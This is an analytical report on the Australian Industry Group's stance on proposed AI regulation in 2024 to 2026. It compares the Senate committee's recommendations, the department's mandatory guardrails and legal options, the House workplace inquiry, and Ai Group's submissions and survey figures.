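# The Australian Industry Group and the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence

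## What was the Senate inquiry, and did Ai Group take part?

The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) is a national association of employers. The "Ai" stands for "Australian Industry", not artificial intelligence, so the name is awkward to look up in the records of an inquiry into AI.

In 2024 the Senate, the upper house of Australia's federal parliament, set up a select committee (a temporary committee with one inquiry to run) to look at AI as a whole. In November the committee recommended a new AI law for the whole economy. Its published lists include no submission or witness from Ai Group. Ai Group did respond to a separate consultation by the federal industry department, which ran alongside the inquiry. That consultation covered legal duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI, meaning AI that could do serious harm.

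### Ai Group and its interest in AI law

Ai Group traces its work for Australian business back 150 years. *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, its October 2024 reply to the department, describes a membership ranging from large international companies to family-run firms. The association took its present form in 1998, when the Metal Trades Industry Association merged with the Australian Chamber of Manufactures. Innes Willox was chief executive throughout the Senate inquiry, and Louise McGrath, the head of industry development and policy, signed the October 2024 reply. Much of the association's work is in workplace relations, where it advises members on employment law and argues for employers before the national workplace tribunal.

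That work explains most of Ai Group's interest in AI rules. Few of its members build AI models. Far more buy and use AI tools, which makes them "deployers" rather than "developers" in the terms of the debate, and the department proposed duties for both. Some of the department's examples of possibly high-risk AI are tools for hiring and managing staff. The Australian Senate's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), repeats them: a service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job, a rostering system that ignores an employee's caring duties, and a system that rates workers' performance. The department thought that software that fills in payroll data from attendance records would probably not be high-risk. The committee was uneasy even about that, because a payroll error can seriously harm a worker.

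So an AI law could cover an employer with no AI developers on staff, adding to the many laws it must already follow. Ai Group called Australian workplace regulation "exceptionally prescriptive and complicated" and pointed to separate federal, state and territory rules on industrial relations, discrimination, safety, surveillance and workers' compensation, among others. Ai Group also worried that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) might have to hire compliance staff or consultants to meet the new duties.

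### The committee

The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 and gave it seven matters to consider:

- recent trends and opportunities in AI, generative AI in particular
- risks and harms such as bias, discrimination and error
- what other countries were doing to reduce the risks
- ways of adopting AI that would benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth
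- how to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions
- AI's effects on the environment

None of the seven terms of reference mentions work or employers, but the longest chapter in the committee's report, at about 45 pages, is on industry, business and workers. More than half of that chapter concerns the creative industries and health care.

Six senators sat on the committee. The chair was Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party, a former head of the Transport Workers' Union, and the deputy chair was David Shoebridge of the Greens. The other four were Lisa Darmanin of Labor, who replaced Fatima Payman on 4 July 2024; James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Liberal-National Coalition, then in opposition; and David Pocock, an independent. The membership page mistakenly lists Reynolds as Labor. Labor held two of the six seats, so it could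 not adopt a recommendation alone. Another Labor senator, Varun Ghosh, was a participating member.

The committee held six days of hearings, five in Canberra (20 May, 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September) and one in Sydney (21 May). In Sydney it heard from the Australian Council of Trade Unions and two technology industry bodies, and on 16 August the senators questioned Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

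The committee's final report was originally due on 19 September 2024. On 17 September, the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could examine the role of generative AI in the United States election. The committee concluded that this role was not large. It published an interim report on AI and elections in October 2024, which the final report misdates to 2023. The final report came out on 26 November with 13 recommendations, all listed on the page for Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024).

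### The department's guardrails and its three options

In June 2023, before the inquiry began, the industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, which received 510 submissions. In its interim response in January 2024, the government accepted that existing law did not deal adequately with the risks. It also reported that industry groups mostly wanted existing laws strengthened, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act like the European Union's.

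In September 2024 the department released its proposals paper on "mandatory guardrails", its term for the duties it wanted to place on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. There were ten. In brief, an organisation would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that shows who is responsible for its AI and how it will comply
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
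4. test a system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that a human can oversee the system and step in
6. tell people when AI is making decisions about them, dealing with them or producing what they see
7. give people a way to challenge what the AI did
8. share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
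10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that it has met the other nine

The department also asked which AI should count as high-risk, and whether that category should include general-purpose AI models. These have many possible uses and include the large language models behind chatbots.

The department also offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law. To compare them, suppose a supermarket chain buys an AI tool to sort job applications and a hospital buys another to read scans.

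Under Option 1, Parliament would adapt existing laws one at a time. The supermarket's duties might come from amendments to employment and discrimination law, and the hospital's from amendments to the law on medical devices. Each set of rules could fit its own field closely, but the two sets might use different definitions and take effect years apart, and some third use of AI might not be covered by either.

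Option 2 was a framework law, in which Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend existing laws to match. The supermarket would still answer to its existing regulators, but "high-risk" would have the same meaning for the supermarket and the hospital.

Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy. Its duties would apply directly to the supermarket and the hospital, whatever other laws covered them. This would close gaps but could make firms comply with overlapping rules, a risk the committee conceded when it chose Option 3. Ai Group preferred a blend of Options 1 and 2.

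The inquiry's evidence is of limited use in assessing these options because at least five of the six hearings took place before the proposals paper first set them out. Witnesses in May, July and August could speak for or against an AI Act in general, and several did, but they could not compare the three options.

### Who took part

Appendix 1 to the committee's report, which is also online as Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*, lists 245 numbered submissions, none under Ai Group's name. Ai Group is also not named beside any of the 59 answers to questions on notice (written replies to senators' questions) or the seven documents that witnesses tabled. The list of witnesses in Appendix 2 does not include Ai Group either.

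Parliament withheld the names of nine submitters (numbers 7 and 222 to 229) and kept submission 245 confidential, so the lists rule out only a public submission under Ai Group's own name. An anonymous or confidential one seems unlikely, since the association gave its views on AI under its own name elsewhere that year.

The report's text supports this. Chapters 1 to 5, which cover AI regulation, the local AI industry, workplaces and automated decisions, do not cite Ai Group. One would expect to find it in Chapter 4, where the committee weighed the productivity case for AI against unions' fears. The employer association that appears there repeatedly is the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI). ACCI cited an International Labour Organisation estimate that AI could fully automate only 2.3% of the world's jobs but could boost 13% of them, and a World Economic Forum finding that half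 of employers expected AI to create jobs. It also pressed for retraining. On the other side were the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the Victorian Trades Hall Council and the unions for shop, finance and media workers.

Three bodies that did take part are easy to mistake for Ai Group. The Kingston AI Group (submission 122) is the most likely to be confused with it, because a case-insensitive search for "Ai Group" also finds its name. This group of AI researchers wanted a national body to audit AI, and its chair, Professor Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide, gave evidence on 16 July. The Australian Information Industry Association (submission 73) represents technology companies, and its chief executive, Simon Bush, gave evidence in Sydney. Digital Industry Group Incorporated (submission 155) represents online platforms.

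Business as a whole was well represented. These are some of the associations on the submissions list whose views the committee reported, in writing or from a hearing:

| Association | Submission | A point the committee reported |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry | 37 | The EU's AI Act overlaps with its data protection law and could duplicate duties for business |
| Insurance Council of Australia | 46 | Stronger local AI capability would help build Australian values into AI systems |
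| Australian Information Industry Association | 73 | Developers who have spent billions on a model should not have to open its algorithm to everyone |
| Tech Council of Australia | 74 | Liability is hard to assign when many firms contribute to one AI product |
| Financial Services Council | 135 | Government should avoid red tape where industry rules already cover the risk |
| Digital Industry Group Incorporated | 155 | Government should consider clarifying and strengthening existing laws before passing AI-specific ones |

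The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (147) and the Australian Retailers Association (171) also made submissions. Two footnotes in Chapter 3 attribute submission 37 to the Tech Council, but that number is ACCI's on the Parliament of Australia list.

Like Ai Group, the Business Council of Australia, which represents the biggest companies, is not on the list. The committee still quoted the council's chief executive, Bran Black, from a newspaper article he wrote with the head of Google in Australia. The senators were willing to use business opinion that they had not received as evidence, but they did not use Ai Group's, at least in those five chapters.

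One can only guess why Ai Group did not take part, but a plausible reason is that another inquiry suited it better. In April 2024 a House of Representatives committee began examining the digital transformation of workplaces, which is much closer to Ai Group's main business, and Ai Group made a submission in June. The senators deferred to that inquiry on job losses, algorithmic management and workplace surveillance, saying they had not had time to explore these issues properly.

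Ai Group's views could still have reached the committee through the department's consultation on its proposals paper. The committee relied partly on responses to that paper when it chose between the three options, and the Australian Senate report names the Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council among the respondents. Ai Group sent its October paper to the same consultation some weeks before the committee reported, but the report doesn't show whether any senator read it. The committee attributed the case for adapting existing laws instead of writing a new one particularly to "the big tech companies developing general purpose AI models", not to employers who would use the tools.

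## What did Ai Group tell government and Parliament about AI rules in 2024?

Ai Group made two written submissions on AI rules in 2024. In June it told a House of Representatives committee that workplace law needed no AI guardrails. On 4 October it took a softer position, telling the industry department that most of the proposed guardrails were reasonable, provided that small firms got help and workplace relations was handled separately. The October submission is the better guide to Ai Group's view of the plans before the senators, because it was a reply to the proposals paper.

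### Risk levels and general-purpose models

The department gave people four weeks to respond, and Ai Group did so on the last day. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that 275 submissions had been published by 17 October.

The department wanted to define high-risk AI by principles. Ai Group supported that but asked for clear examples and case studies, because an employer can't easily tell from a principle whether it covers the firm's own rostering software. It also objected to a "binary" label that treats all consequences as equally catastrophic. It preferred a model like Australia's fire danger ratings, which use the same four levels in every state (moderate, high, extreme and catastrophic), each with advice on what to do.

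This objection is partly wrong, because the department never proposed to treat all AI as equally dangerous. But under its scheme, a system would either be subject to the guardrails or not. A graded scale could put lighter duties on systems in the middle of the range. Ai Group did not say how many levels it wanted or which duties each should carry. The fire rating analogy doesn't help much there, because a fire rating warns people about the danger on a given day, while a legal scale has to specify who owes which duties to whom. Four levels would also create three boundaries to dispute instead of one.

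Ai Group called it "understandable" to class general-purpose models as high-risk, given their potential for unforeseen risks, but asked the department to specify the indicators, such as technical capabilities and potential impacts. It also worried that a very limited model might count as general-purpose just because many industries use it. Hospitals, courts and call centres, for example, can all use the same speech transcription model, though it does only one thing. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* also complained that the department's description of general-purpose models "lacks specificity".

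### The legal route

Ai Group addressed the choice between the three legal options in two sentences, recommending a blend of Option 1 (adapting existing laws one by one) and Option 2 (a framework law). It argued that a framework would bring some consistency, but that certain fields, "Workplace Relations in particular", needed their own approach to avoid unintended consequences, which it did not specify. It did not argue against Option 3, the economy-wide AI Act, so readers have to infer its opposition from its choice.

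Under the blend, the hospital's scan reader might come under the framework's shared definitions, while the supermarket's hiring tool might be covered by rules written for employment. Ai Group left open whether those employment rules would contain the guardrails.

### Guardrail by guardrail

Ai Group commented on eight of the ten guardrails under their own headings and accepted the aim of all eight.

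| Guardrail | Ai Group's view | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Agreed | Duties that scale with size; simpler reporting for smaller firms |
| 2. Risk management | "Critical" | Government templates or frameworks |
| 3. Data | Supported | Achievable guidance on biased training data; consistency with other data duties |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | "Vital", but objected to long-running duties | A central repository for test results and significant incidents |
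| 5. Human oversight | No comment | Nothing |
| 6. Telling people about AI | Supported | Simple standard labels; rules that vary by field and may not apply in emergencies |
| 7. Ways to challenge AI | Supported where no human oversees the decision | Clear complaint channels; simpler procedures for SMEs |
| 8. Sharing information in the supply chain | No comment under its own heading | Protection for confidential data, raised elsewhere |
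| 9. Records | Necessary | Guidance on what to keep and for how long, in line with existing law |
| 10. Conformity assessments | "Valuable" | A certification program with tiers for size and resources |

Ai Group mentioned human oversight only in passing, which is odd for an employer association, since managers would do much of the overseeing. The subject came up when Ai Group backed a process for challenging AI decisions "in circumstances where there is no human oversight". Read literally, this might deny the process to an applicant rejected by the supermarket's AI if a manager had approved the shortlist. Ai Group may have meant only that the process matters most when no human has reviewed the decision.

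Ai Group's complaint about monitoring is easier to follow. A developer that sold a hiring tool would have to keep checking how it performs inside the buyer's business. Ai Group said this would tie the two companies together for longer than a sale normally does and discourage small firms from building AI. The burden is real, but there is also a sound reason for the duty, since a tool that worked well on last year's applicants may do badly on next year's.

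### Shared test results and trade secrets

Ai Group's most specific idea was a central repository, run by the government, where firms would report and share test results and significant incidents. Ai Group said this would "reduce the burden on individual companies". The idea conflicts with a warning two pages later in the same submission that sharing detailed test data could force companies to disclose proprietary information and could let outsiders get hold of customer data or trade secrets.

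Ai Group didn't say who could open the repository, and whether the two positions are compatible depends on that. If only a regulator could, the vendors' secrets would be fairly safe, and Ai Group's proposed standard confidentiality agreements, which would limit the data to regulatory use, would make sense. But the burden would hardly fall, because the supermarket couldn't look up how its hiring tool had done in another retailer's tests. If the supermarket could look, it would save some work, but the vendor's competitors might be able to look too.

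Ai Group also suggested anonymising the data, which protects the customers and job applicants who appear in it. To protect the vendor, the repository would also have to hide the product's name, which would make the results useless to a buyer. A workable compromise might be to publish incidents and summary scores while the regulator keeps the underlying data, but Ai Group did not propose one. Its members include both buyers and vendors, which may be why it asked for results that would inform buyers and for protection for vendors.

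### The cost to small firms

Ai Group raised SMEs under nearly every heading of its October submission. It predicted that small firms would have to pay for compliance staff and consultants, have less to spend on research and expansion, and lose ground to larger rivals. It also expected fewer new firms to enter the market and the changeover to disrupt daily operations. The argument depends on compliance costs being largely fixed. A firm of 15 people may need almost as much time to write a risk management process as a firm of 1,500, but the larger firm can spread the cost over far more sales.

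The argument is plausible, but Ai Group put no dollar figure on any of it. It asked for grants or subsidies for training, technology and advice, as well as templates and checklists, the tiered certification program, a phased start that would give SMEs more time, and a task force to consult them. It did not ask for small firms to be exempt. It also wanted the rules to match international standards so that firms would not face conflicting duties across borders, but it did not name any standard or foreign law.

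Ai Group conceded that the guardrails could also benefit SMEs by earning customers' trust, improving their risk management and helping them enter markets abroad. It thought small firms could gain a competitive advantage by adopting the rules early. This is in tension with its warning about competitive disadvantage, but both could be true for a while, because a small firm that adopts early might gain on other small firms while still losing ground to big ones. The advantage of adopting early would end once the guardrails bound everyone.

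### The June submission on workplaces

The House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training ran the workplace inquiry after the workplace relations minister, Tony Burke, referred it. The inquiry received 66 submissions, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the report. Ai Group took a much harder line in its submission, number 33, than in its October one.

Ai Group concluded in its *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024) that the workplace relations system "requires no change nor the imposition of any guardrails", except changes that would give employers more flexibility. Its main argument was that laws on dismissal, discrimination and harassment had continued to work as personal computers, email and the internet changed work. It said workers would keep their rights to redundancy pay, consultation about change and a fair hearing before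 dismissal, whatever software their employer used. Ai Group expected some workers to gain from AI, for example if a hiring tool ignored the career breaks that human recruiters hold against women, and thought unions would find AI useful for organising.

The House committee heard evidence that weakens the comparison with email. Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*, the fifth chapter of the committee's report, cites another employer body, ACCI, in saying that it remains unsettled whether introducing AI is the kind of major change that triggers consultation. The Finance Sector Union described an insurer that used AI to change rosters and then could not explain the new rosters to staff because it didn't understand how the AI had informed the changes, a problem email never posed. The committee also cited an abandoned Amazon hiring tool that reportedly marked down applications containing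 the word "women's". Ai Group had said only that AI may help reduce bias, which could still be true, but such cases make it harder to assume that existing safeguards are enough.

Ai Group was also inconsistent about those safeguards. It called workplace laws "a minefield of technicalities and ambiguities", then concluded a few pages later that the system was "fit for purpose". It also complained that modern awards, which set minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation, were not "fit-for-purpose" for digital change. Presumably it meant that the system protects workers well enough but restricts employers too much.

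Ai Group's requests follow from that view. For example, it asked for an AI payroll tool, built or accredited by the government, that would guarantee correct pay under the awards. It also wanted the law changed in employers' favour, with a "safe harbour" protecting those who relied on such software in good faith from liability if the software got the pay wrong. Ai Group pointed out that underpaying staff could soon bring criminal penalties.

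Most of the other requests were about skills. Ai Group wanted public money for basic literacy and digital skills, short courses known as micro-credentials, and retraining for people whose jobs change. It suggested a service to match displaced workers with employers, and perhaps a redesigned apprenticeship for older workers. It also asked for practical guidance on AI risks, incentives for research and development, and support for employer associations, including itself, to share good practice with their members.

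### What the survey can support

The figures in both submissions come from a survey that Ai Group's Centre for Education and Training runs every two years. Ai Group's *The digital and AI revolution, jobs and skills* (2024) reports that 251 businesses responded in the first quarter of 2024, together employing the equivalent of 291,232 full-time staff. Manufacturers made up 52% of the sample. Most Australian businesses have fewer than 20 employees, but only 22% of those surveyed did, and 27% had 200 or more. A random sample of 251 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points. This sample over-represented larger firms and manufacturers, so it is better evidence about firms like Ai Group's members than about Australian business as a whole.

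The main finding on adoption was that 41% of the businesses had no engagement with AI. The most common uses were business analytics (37%), improving operations and cutting costs (36%), and automating labour-intensive tasks (33%), followed by customer service (28%) and finding new commercial opportunities (19%).

Ai Group described these uses in three different ways. In the survey report, 37% of businesses were using AI for analytics. In the June submission, they were "looking to" use it. In the press release, *Cyber security skills top priority for businesses* (2024), the 37% was a share of only the firms that already used AI, which would be about 22% of the whole sample. The survey report is probably right, because "no engagement" was one of the answers to the same question.

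Ai Group reported no engagement among 27% of small firms, 29% of medium ones and 7% of large ones, but these figures can't average to the overall 41%. The most likely explanation is that firms could tick several answers and Ai Group calculated the size figures as shares of all ticks. The published answers add up to 194%, and 41 is about 21% of 194, which is roughly what the size figures would average. If so, 41% is still the share of all firms reporting no engagement, but the size figures don't show what share of small firms had yet to start.

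The businesses said they were held back by a poor understanding of the opportunities (63%), skills gaps (53%) and a lack of skills among their leaders (41%). Some small firms told Ai Group that they were waiting because the technology might soon be obsolete. Few businesses cited regulatory barriers or risk. Ai Group published that finding in its survey report in May but left it out of the text of both submissions, where it would have weakened the warnings about red tape. The finding doesn't refute those warnings, though, because the firms answered months before the department proposed the guardrails.

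In both June and October, Ai Group cited figures on how businesses expected AI to affect headcount. Of those asked, 15% expected a net increase, 62% no net change and 23% a net decrease. Ai Group correctly stressed that most expected no net change, but businesses expecting a decrease outnumbered those expecting an increase by about three to two. The figures also count businesses, not jobs, so a factory that expects to cut 200 workers counts the same as a workshop that expects to hire one.

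Ai Group didn't give the sample size in the text of either submission, and it may be lower than 251 for this question. According to Ai Group's *The big picture, jobs and skills* (2024), the survey first asked businesses which trends would affect them over the next two years, then what each trend would do to jobs. For at least one trend, demand for sustainable practices, Ai Group reported the jobs answers only for firms that had picked it. If it treated AI the same way, the 15%, 62% and 23% exclude firms that didn't expect AI to affect them. If all 251 firms answered, these percentages represent about 38, 156 and 58 businesses.

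### How the House committee used the evidence

Ai Group did not testify to the House committee. Parliament of Australia's *Public hearings* lists the witnesses at all 11 hearings, and the employer associations among them are the Business Council of Australia and ACCI, which both appeared on 19 July 2024. The committee therefore received Ai Group's case only in writing. It tabled its report, *The Future of Work*, on 11 February 2025.

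The committee used Ai Group mainly as a source of statistics. In the third chapter, Parliament of Australia's *Opportunities*, it cited Ai Group first among those who thought that many employers had not grasped what AI could do for them, and it repeated that view as its own at the chapter's end. It quoted the 53% and 41% figures on skills and reprinted Ai Group's chart of how businesses planned to fill skills gaps. The chart's source note cites page 60 of the submission, which has only 18 pages. The committee attributed the safe harbour idea to "some employers", citing the federal employment department, and noted a concern that such protection could weaken human supervision.

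On the law, the committee recommended almost the opposite of what Ai Group had asked for. The 21 recommendations in Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* (2025) include classing AI used for hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal as high-risk and adopting the department's mandatory guardrails. The committee also wanted a ban on AI making final decisions without human oversight, stronger duties to consult workers, and a review of the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law, to ensure that employers stay liable for decisions made with AI.

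Ai Group fared better on practical help, where the committee recommended micro-credentials, the sharing of good practice, and grants, guidance and cheaper compliance software for SMEs. Ai Group can't take much credit for this, because other business groups had asked for similar things, and the committee cited three of them, not Ai Group, when it discussed micro-credentials.

The Australian Government (2026) replied in March 2026 that existing workplace laws cover the issues the committee raised, but that it would analyse whether they still work well as AI spreads. This was closer to Ai Group's view of the law, except on the safe harbour. The government wrote that employers "cannot shift liability to AI systems".

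## Where did the committee's recommendations and Ai Group's position agree and differ?

The committee and Ai Group both wanted to define high-risk AI by principles, with examples attached, and both could accept a high-risk label for general-purpose models. They disagreed about whether Australia needed an AI Act, and they disagreed most about AI at work.

### A new Act or existing laws

In Recommendation 1, the committee asked the government for a dedicated law on high-risk AI, in line with Option 3. It explained why in Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the second chapter of its report. It rejected Option 1, adapting existing laws one by one, because it expected "siloed, inconsistent regulation" that would make existing gaps worse. It saw merit in both other options, partly because some existing laws, such as those on industrial relations and workplace safety,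 would need amending anyway.

The committee favoured Option 3 largely because it feared fragmentation. If Parliament reformed some areas of law first, people's rights in other areas might go unprotected, and Parliament would have to keep updating many statutes as the technology changed. The committee also thought a single Act would fit better with what the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States were doing or planning. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risk of duplicated duties.

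Fragmentation is a good argument against Option 1 but a weaker one against Option 2, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), classes Options 2 and 3 as whole-of-economy approaches. The main difference is that Option 3, an AI Act, would have its own enforcement powers instead of relying on existing regulators. The committee's point about updating many statutes is stronger, because Option 2 depends on amending them. The committee's appeal to foreign practice was weak. The EU's Act had been in force since August 2024, but Canada's bill was still before its parliament and the British government had only announced one.

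Ai Group's blend of Options 1 and 2 would have created a framework law, with workplace relations treated separately. The committee also singled out workplace law, but it wanted stronger workplace protections on top of a general Act, while Ai Group wanted to keep general AI rules from upsetting the existing system. Ai Group described workplace rights and duties as "interdependent" and mostly carefully balanced between employers and workers. Its concern is fair, because a new right to challenge an AI-made roster, for example, could give a worker two procedures for the same complaint. But the department had also found that many existing laws assume a human is making the decisions, which leaves it unclear who is responsible when software makes them.

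Other groups were more definite than Ai Group. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network backed Option 3 in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), with room for extra rules in particular fields. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called Option 3 too heavy-handed in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) and asked for a narrow version of Option 2. It also wanted this framework to consist of principles "rather than explicit legislation", which is hard to reconcile with Option 2, a framework law.

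The committee's two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They relied on evidence from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and Digital Industry Group Incorporated. Ai Group's view would have only partly supported their case, because Ai Group accepted a framework law from the start.

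### Principles and a list

The department had proposed six principles for deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk. Five concern possible harm to a person's human rights, to their health or safety, to their legal position, to groups of people, and to society or the economy as a whole. The sixth concerns how severe and widespread the harm would be. In Recommendation 2 the committee accepted this approach and asked for a list of high-risk uses as well. It wanted both because it thought a list alone might miss new uses and principles alone might leave people unsure what the law covered. The list would therefore be non-exhaustive, so a use could be high-risk without appearing on it.

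Ai Group had also asked for the principles, but with clear examples and case studies, which carry less legal weight than a list in legislation. If Parliament lists software that ranks job applicants, an employer who uses it can't argue that it is low-risk. A case study in official guidance would only help the employer judge the risk. Listing gives more certainty, but it can also catch harmless uses. The department pointed out that the EU deals with this by exempting some systems, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. The committee did not recommend such an exemption or the graded scale of risk that Ai Group wanted.

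McGrath and Reynolds argued that the list would be redundant if the principles were robust enough. They are right in theory, but a small employer can't easily apply six legal principles when choosing software. On this question, Ai Group was closer to the committee than to the Coalition.

AIIA also wanted a list, but a short one. It pointed out that it was unclear whether a system had to raise concerns under one principle or several to count as high-risk. The department had said only that organisations should consider the principles as a whole. AIIA proposed reserving the high-risk label for a "clear and imminent threat of harm", a test that a hiring tool with a slight bias against women might never meet.

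### General-purpose models

In Recommendation 3, the committee asked the government to put general-purpose models, including large language models, on the list by name. It cited the breadth and scale of the models' possible applications, and the developers' secrecy, market power and poor record of complying with regulation. It also accused the developers of taking copyrighted works and personal data without consent.

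The committee's last complaint was about how Amazon, Google and Meta had answered its questions. Amazon confirmed that it had used a limited number of recordings from its Alexa home devices to improve the service, then referred the senators to its terms and privacy policy. The committee asked Google which of 28 products and services had supplied user data for training, and Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data. Meta confirmed using public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee also cited a Stanford University index from May 2024 that scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 out of 100 for transparency, Google's Gemini at 47 and Amazon's Titan at 41.

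These are good reasons to make the companies disclose more, but weaker reasons to call a model high-risk, because most of them concern the developer's conduct. An open and law-abiding company could build an equally dangerous model. The department gave the better reason that nobody can foresee every use of a highly capable model, and by the time a risk becomes visible it may be too late to prevent the harm. Ai Group found the label "understandable" because of the potential for unforeseen risks, which is much closer to the department's reason.

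The reason for the label affects which models get it. If the worry is unforeseen capability, it makes sense to consider how capable a model is, and Ai Group wanted indicators for that. The department had suggested one possible indicator, a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations used in training. But it was inconsistent about scope, first describing the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models and then proposing guardrails for all general-purpose ones. The committee set no threshold, so a small model that can do several simple jobs would seem to count.

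AIIA rejected the default label outright. It wanted the law to classify general-purpose AI by use, and cited customer service chatbots and small models in non-critical work as potentially low-risk uses. Its objection was much firmer than anything Ai Group wrote, perhaps because AIIA's members include multinational software companies, while most of Ai Group's members buy such products. The examples are persuasive, but they don't address the department's worry that a developer can't know in advance what its customers will do with a model.

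Recommendation 3 also has a drafting problem, because it puts models on a list of uses. The department had put high-risk uses and general-purpose models in separate categories. Merging them makes it unclear whether every use of a language model counts as high-risk, or only building and supplying the model. The committee probably meant the latter, since it wrote that "these developers" would face higher requirements.

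According to Startup Daily, the committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini as examples, but these did not settle the question. In the department's terms, ChatGPT is a system built on a model. Other companies can download and modify Llama, and the committee did not specify who would be responsible for a modified version.

### Who can afford to comply

Some developers had told the department that compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that firms with the resources to develop these models also have the resources to comply. This argument is convincing for Google or Meta, since testing and documenting a leading model costs far less than building and running it.

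This doesn't address Ai Group's concern, which was about SMEs that use or adapt models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models. A small firm that adjusted a downloaded model using its own product manuals could therefore have a developer's duties without Google's resources. The department recognised this problem and asked how much a deployer should be able to change before it became a developer. The EU treats a business as the developer if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The committee did not take up the department's question, and none of its 13 recommendations mentions small firms.

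Ai Group may still have overestimated the cost. The department proposed to give each duty to whoever could best carry it out, and it accepted that deployers often can't test a model themselves. Strict duties on developers could save small firms money. Under the eighth guardrail, a developer would have to tell its business customers about a model's limits and risks, which a small customer has little power to demand. But developers might raise prices to recover the expense. The cost to an SME depends mostly on how the law divides duties between developer and deployer, and neither the committee nor Ai Group proposed a division. AIIA did ask for clearer definitions, complaining that "deployer" was broad enough to include end users.

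### AI at work

The committee explained its three recommendations about work in Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. Recommendation 5 was that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. The committee reasoned that employers have more bargaining power than workers and know more about how the software influences decisions. It also objected to singling out some workplace uses, such as payroll, as safe.

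Recommendation 5 is very broad, because almost any software that deals with pay, hours or leave could affect someone's rights at work. The AI payroll tool that Ai Group had requested in June would probably count as high-risk under it. Ai Group already thought workplace law was too complicated, and the recommendation would have added another set of duties.

The unions argued that existing protections were not keeping up. The Australian Council of Trade Unions expected AI to manage workers in almost every industry. The Victorian Trades Hall Council described software that tracks keystrokes, emails and movements, and linked this surveillance to overwork, stress and burnout. The union for shop workers said rostering apps left casual and part-time staff constantly checking for shifts and made it harder to arrange care for their families.

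Some of this evidence also supports Ai Group's position. The shop workers' union described apps and electronic rostering in general, and noted that legislation and awards already require employers to consult workers about rosters. If employers are ignoring that duty, better enforcement might help more than an AI law. But AI could make the problem worse if managers can't explain how the software produced a roster.

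The unions also argued that consultation works. The Australian Council of Trade Unions cited data showing that workplaces with AI and some form of worker representation were less likely to report hazards such as heavy loads, loud noise and long hours. This is only a correlation, and well-run workplaces may be more likely to have both representation and good safety. The Victorian Trades Hall Council said that British factories had rushed into automation without involving workers, overestimated what AI could do, and had to rehire people a few months after laying them off.

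In Recommendation 6 the committee asked the government to apply work health and safety law to the risks of AI. Under that law, employers must look for risks, reduce them and consult their workers, and workers can stop work if they face a serious and immediate danger. The idea had support beyond the unions, including from Michael Gately, chief executive of the Australian AI company Trellis Data, who compared AI to any other manufactured product. The committee had rejected Option 1 for the economy as a whole, but it was recommending something much like it for workplace safety. The method suits Ai Group's preference for adapting existing law, but the added duties probably would not, given its view in June that the workplace relations system needed no guardrails.

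McGrath and Reynolds supported Recommendation 6 for "legitimate" health and safety risks only, and did not accept that monitoring keystrokes and emails was dehumanising. They opposed Recommendation 5, saying that not every use of AI by people at work is high-risk. But the recommendation covers only AI that affects workers' rights, which would exclude using a chatbot to tidy up a memo. The senators' worry about red tape is more reasonable for a payroll or rostering tool, where the recommendation's wording has few obvious limits.

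Recommendation 7 caused little disagreement. The committee wanted the government to consult workers, unions, employers and employer associations before making further rules on AI at work. Ai Group had offered to keep working with the government and had asked for a task force to consult SMEs. The Coalition senators agreed too, but did not want new requirements for businesses to consult their own staff about using AI.

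### An illustration: a 40-person manufacturer

A hypothetical kitchen cabinet maker with 40 employees pays for two AI tools built by other companies. One is a language model that answers customers' emails, and the other sets the factory's rosters. The table shows the likely effects of each legal option on this company, then of adding Recommendations 3 and 5.

| Change | Customer emails | Rostering |
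|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | New duties only if Parliament amends a law that applies, such as consumer law | New duties if Parliament amends workplace law, perhaps at a different time |
| Option 2 | A shared test of high risk, which this use would probably not meet | The same test, which this use might meet; existing regulators enforce the duties |
| Option 3 | The same test, under an AI Act | The same test, with enforcement under the AI Act; workplace law still applies |
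| Recommendation 3 | The model's developer has duties; the manufacturer might too | No change, unless the tool runs on a general-purpose model |
| Recommendation 5 | No change, unless the company also uses the tool to assess staff | High-risk if the rosters affect workers' rights |

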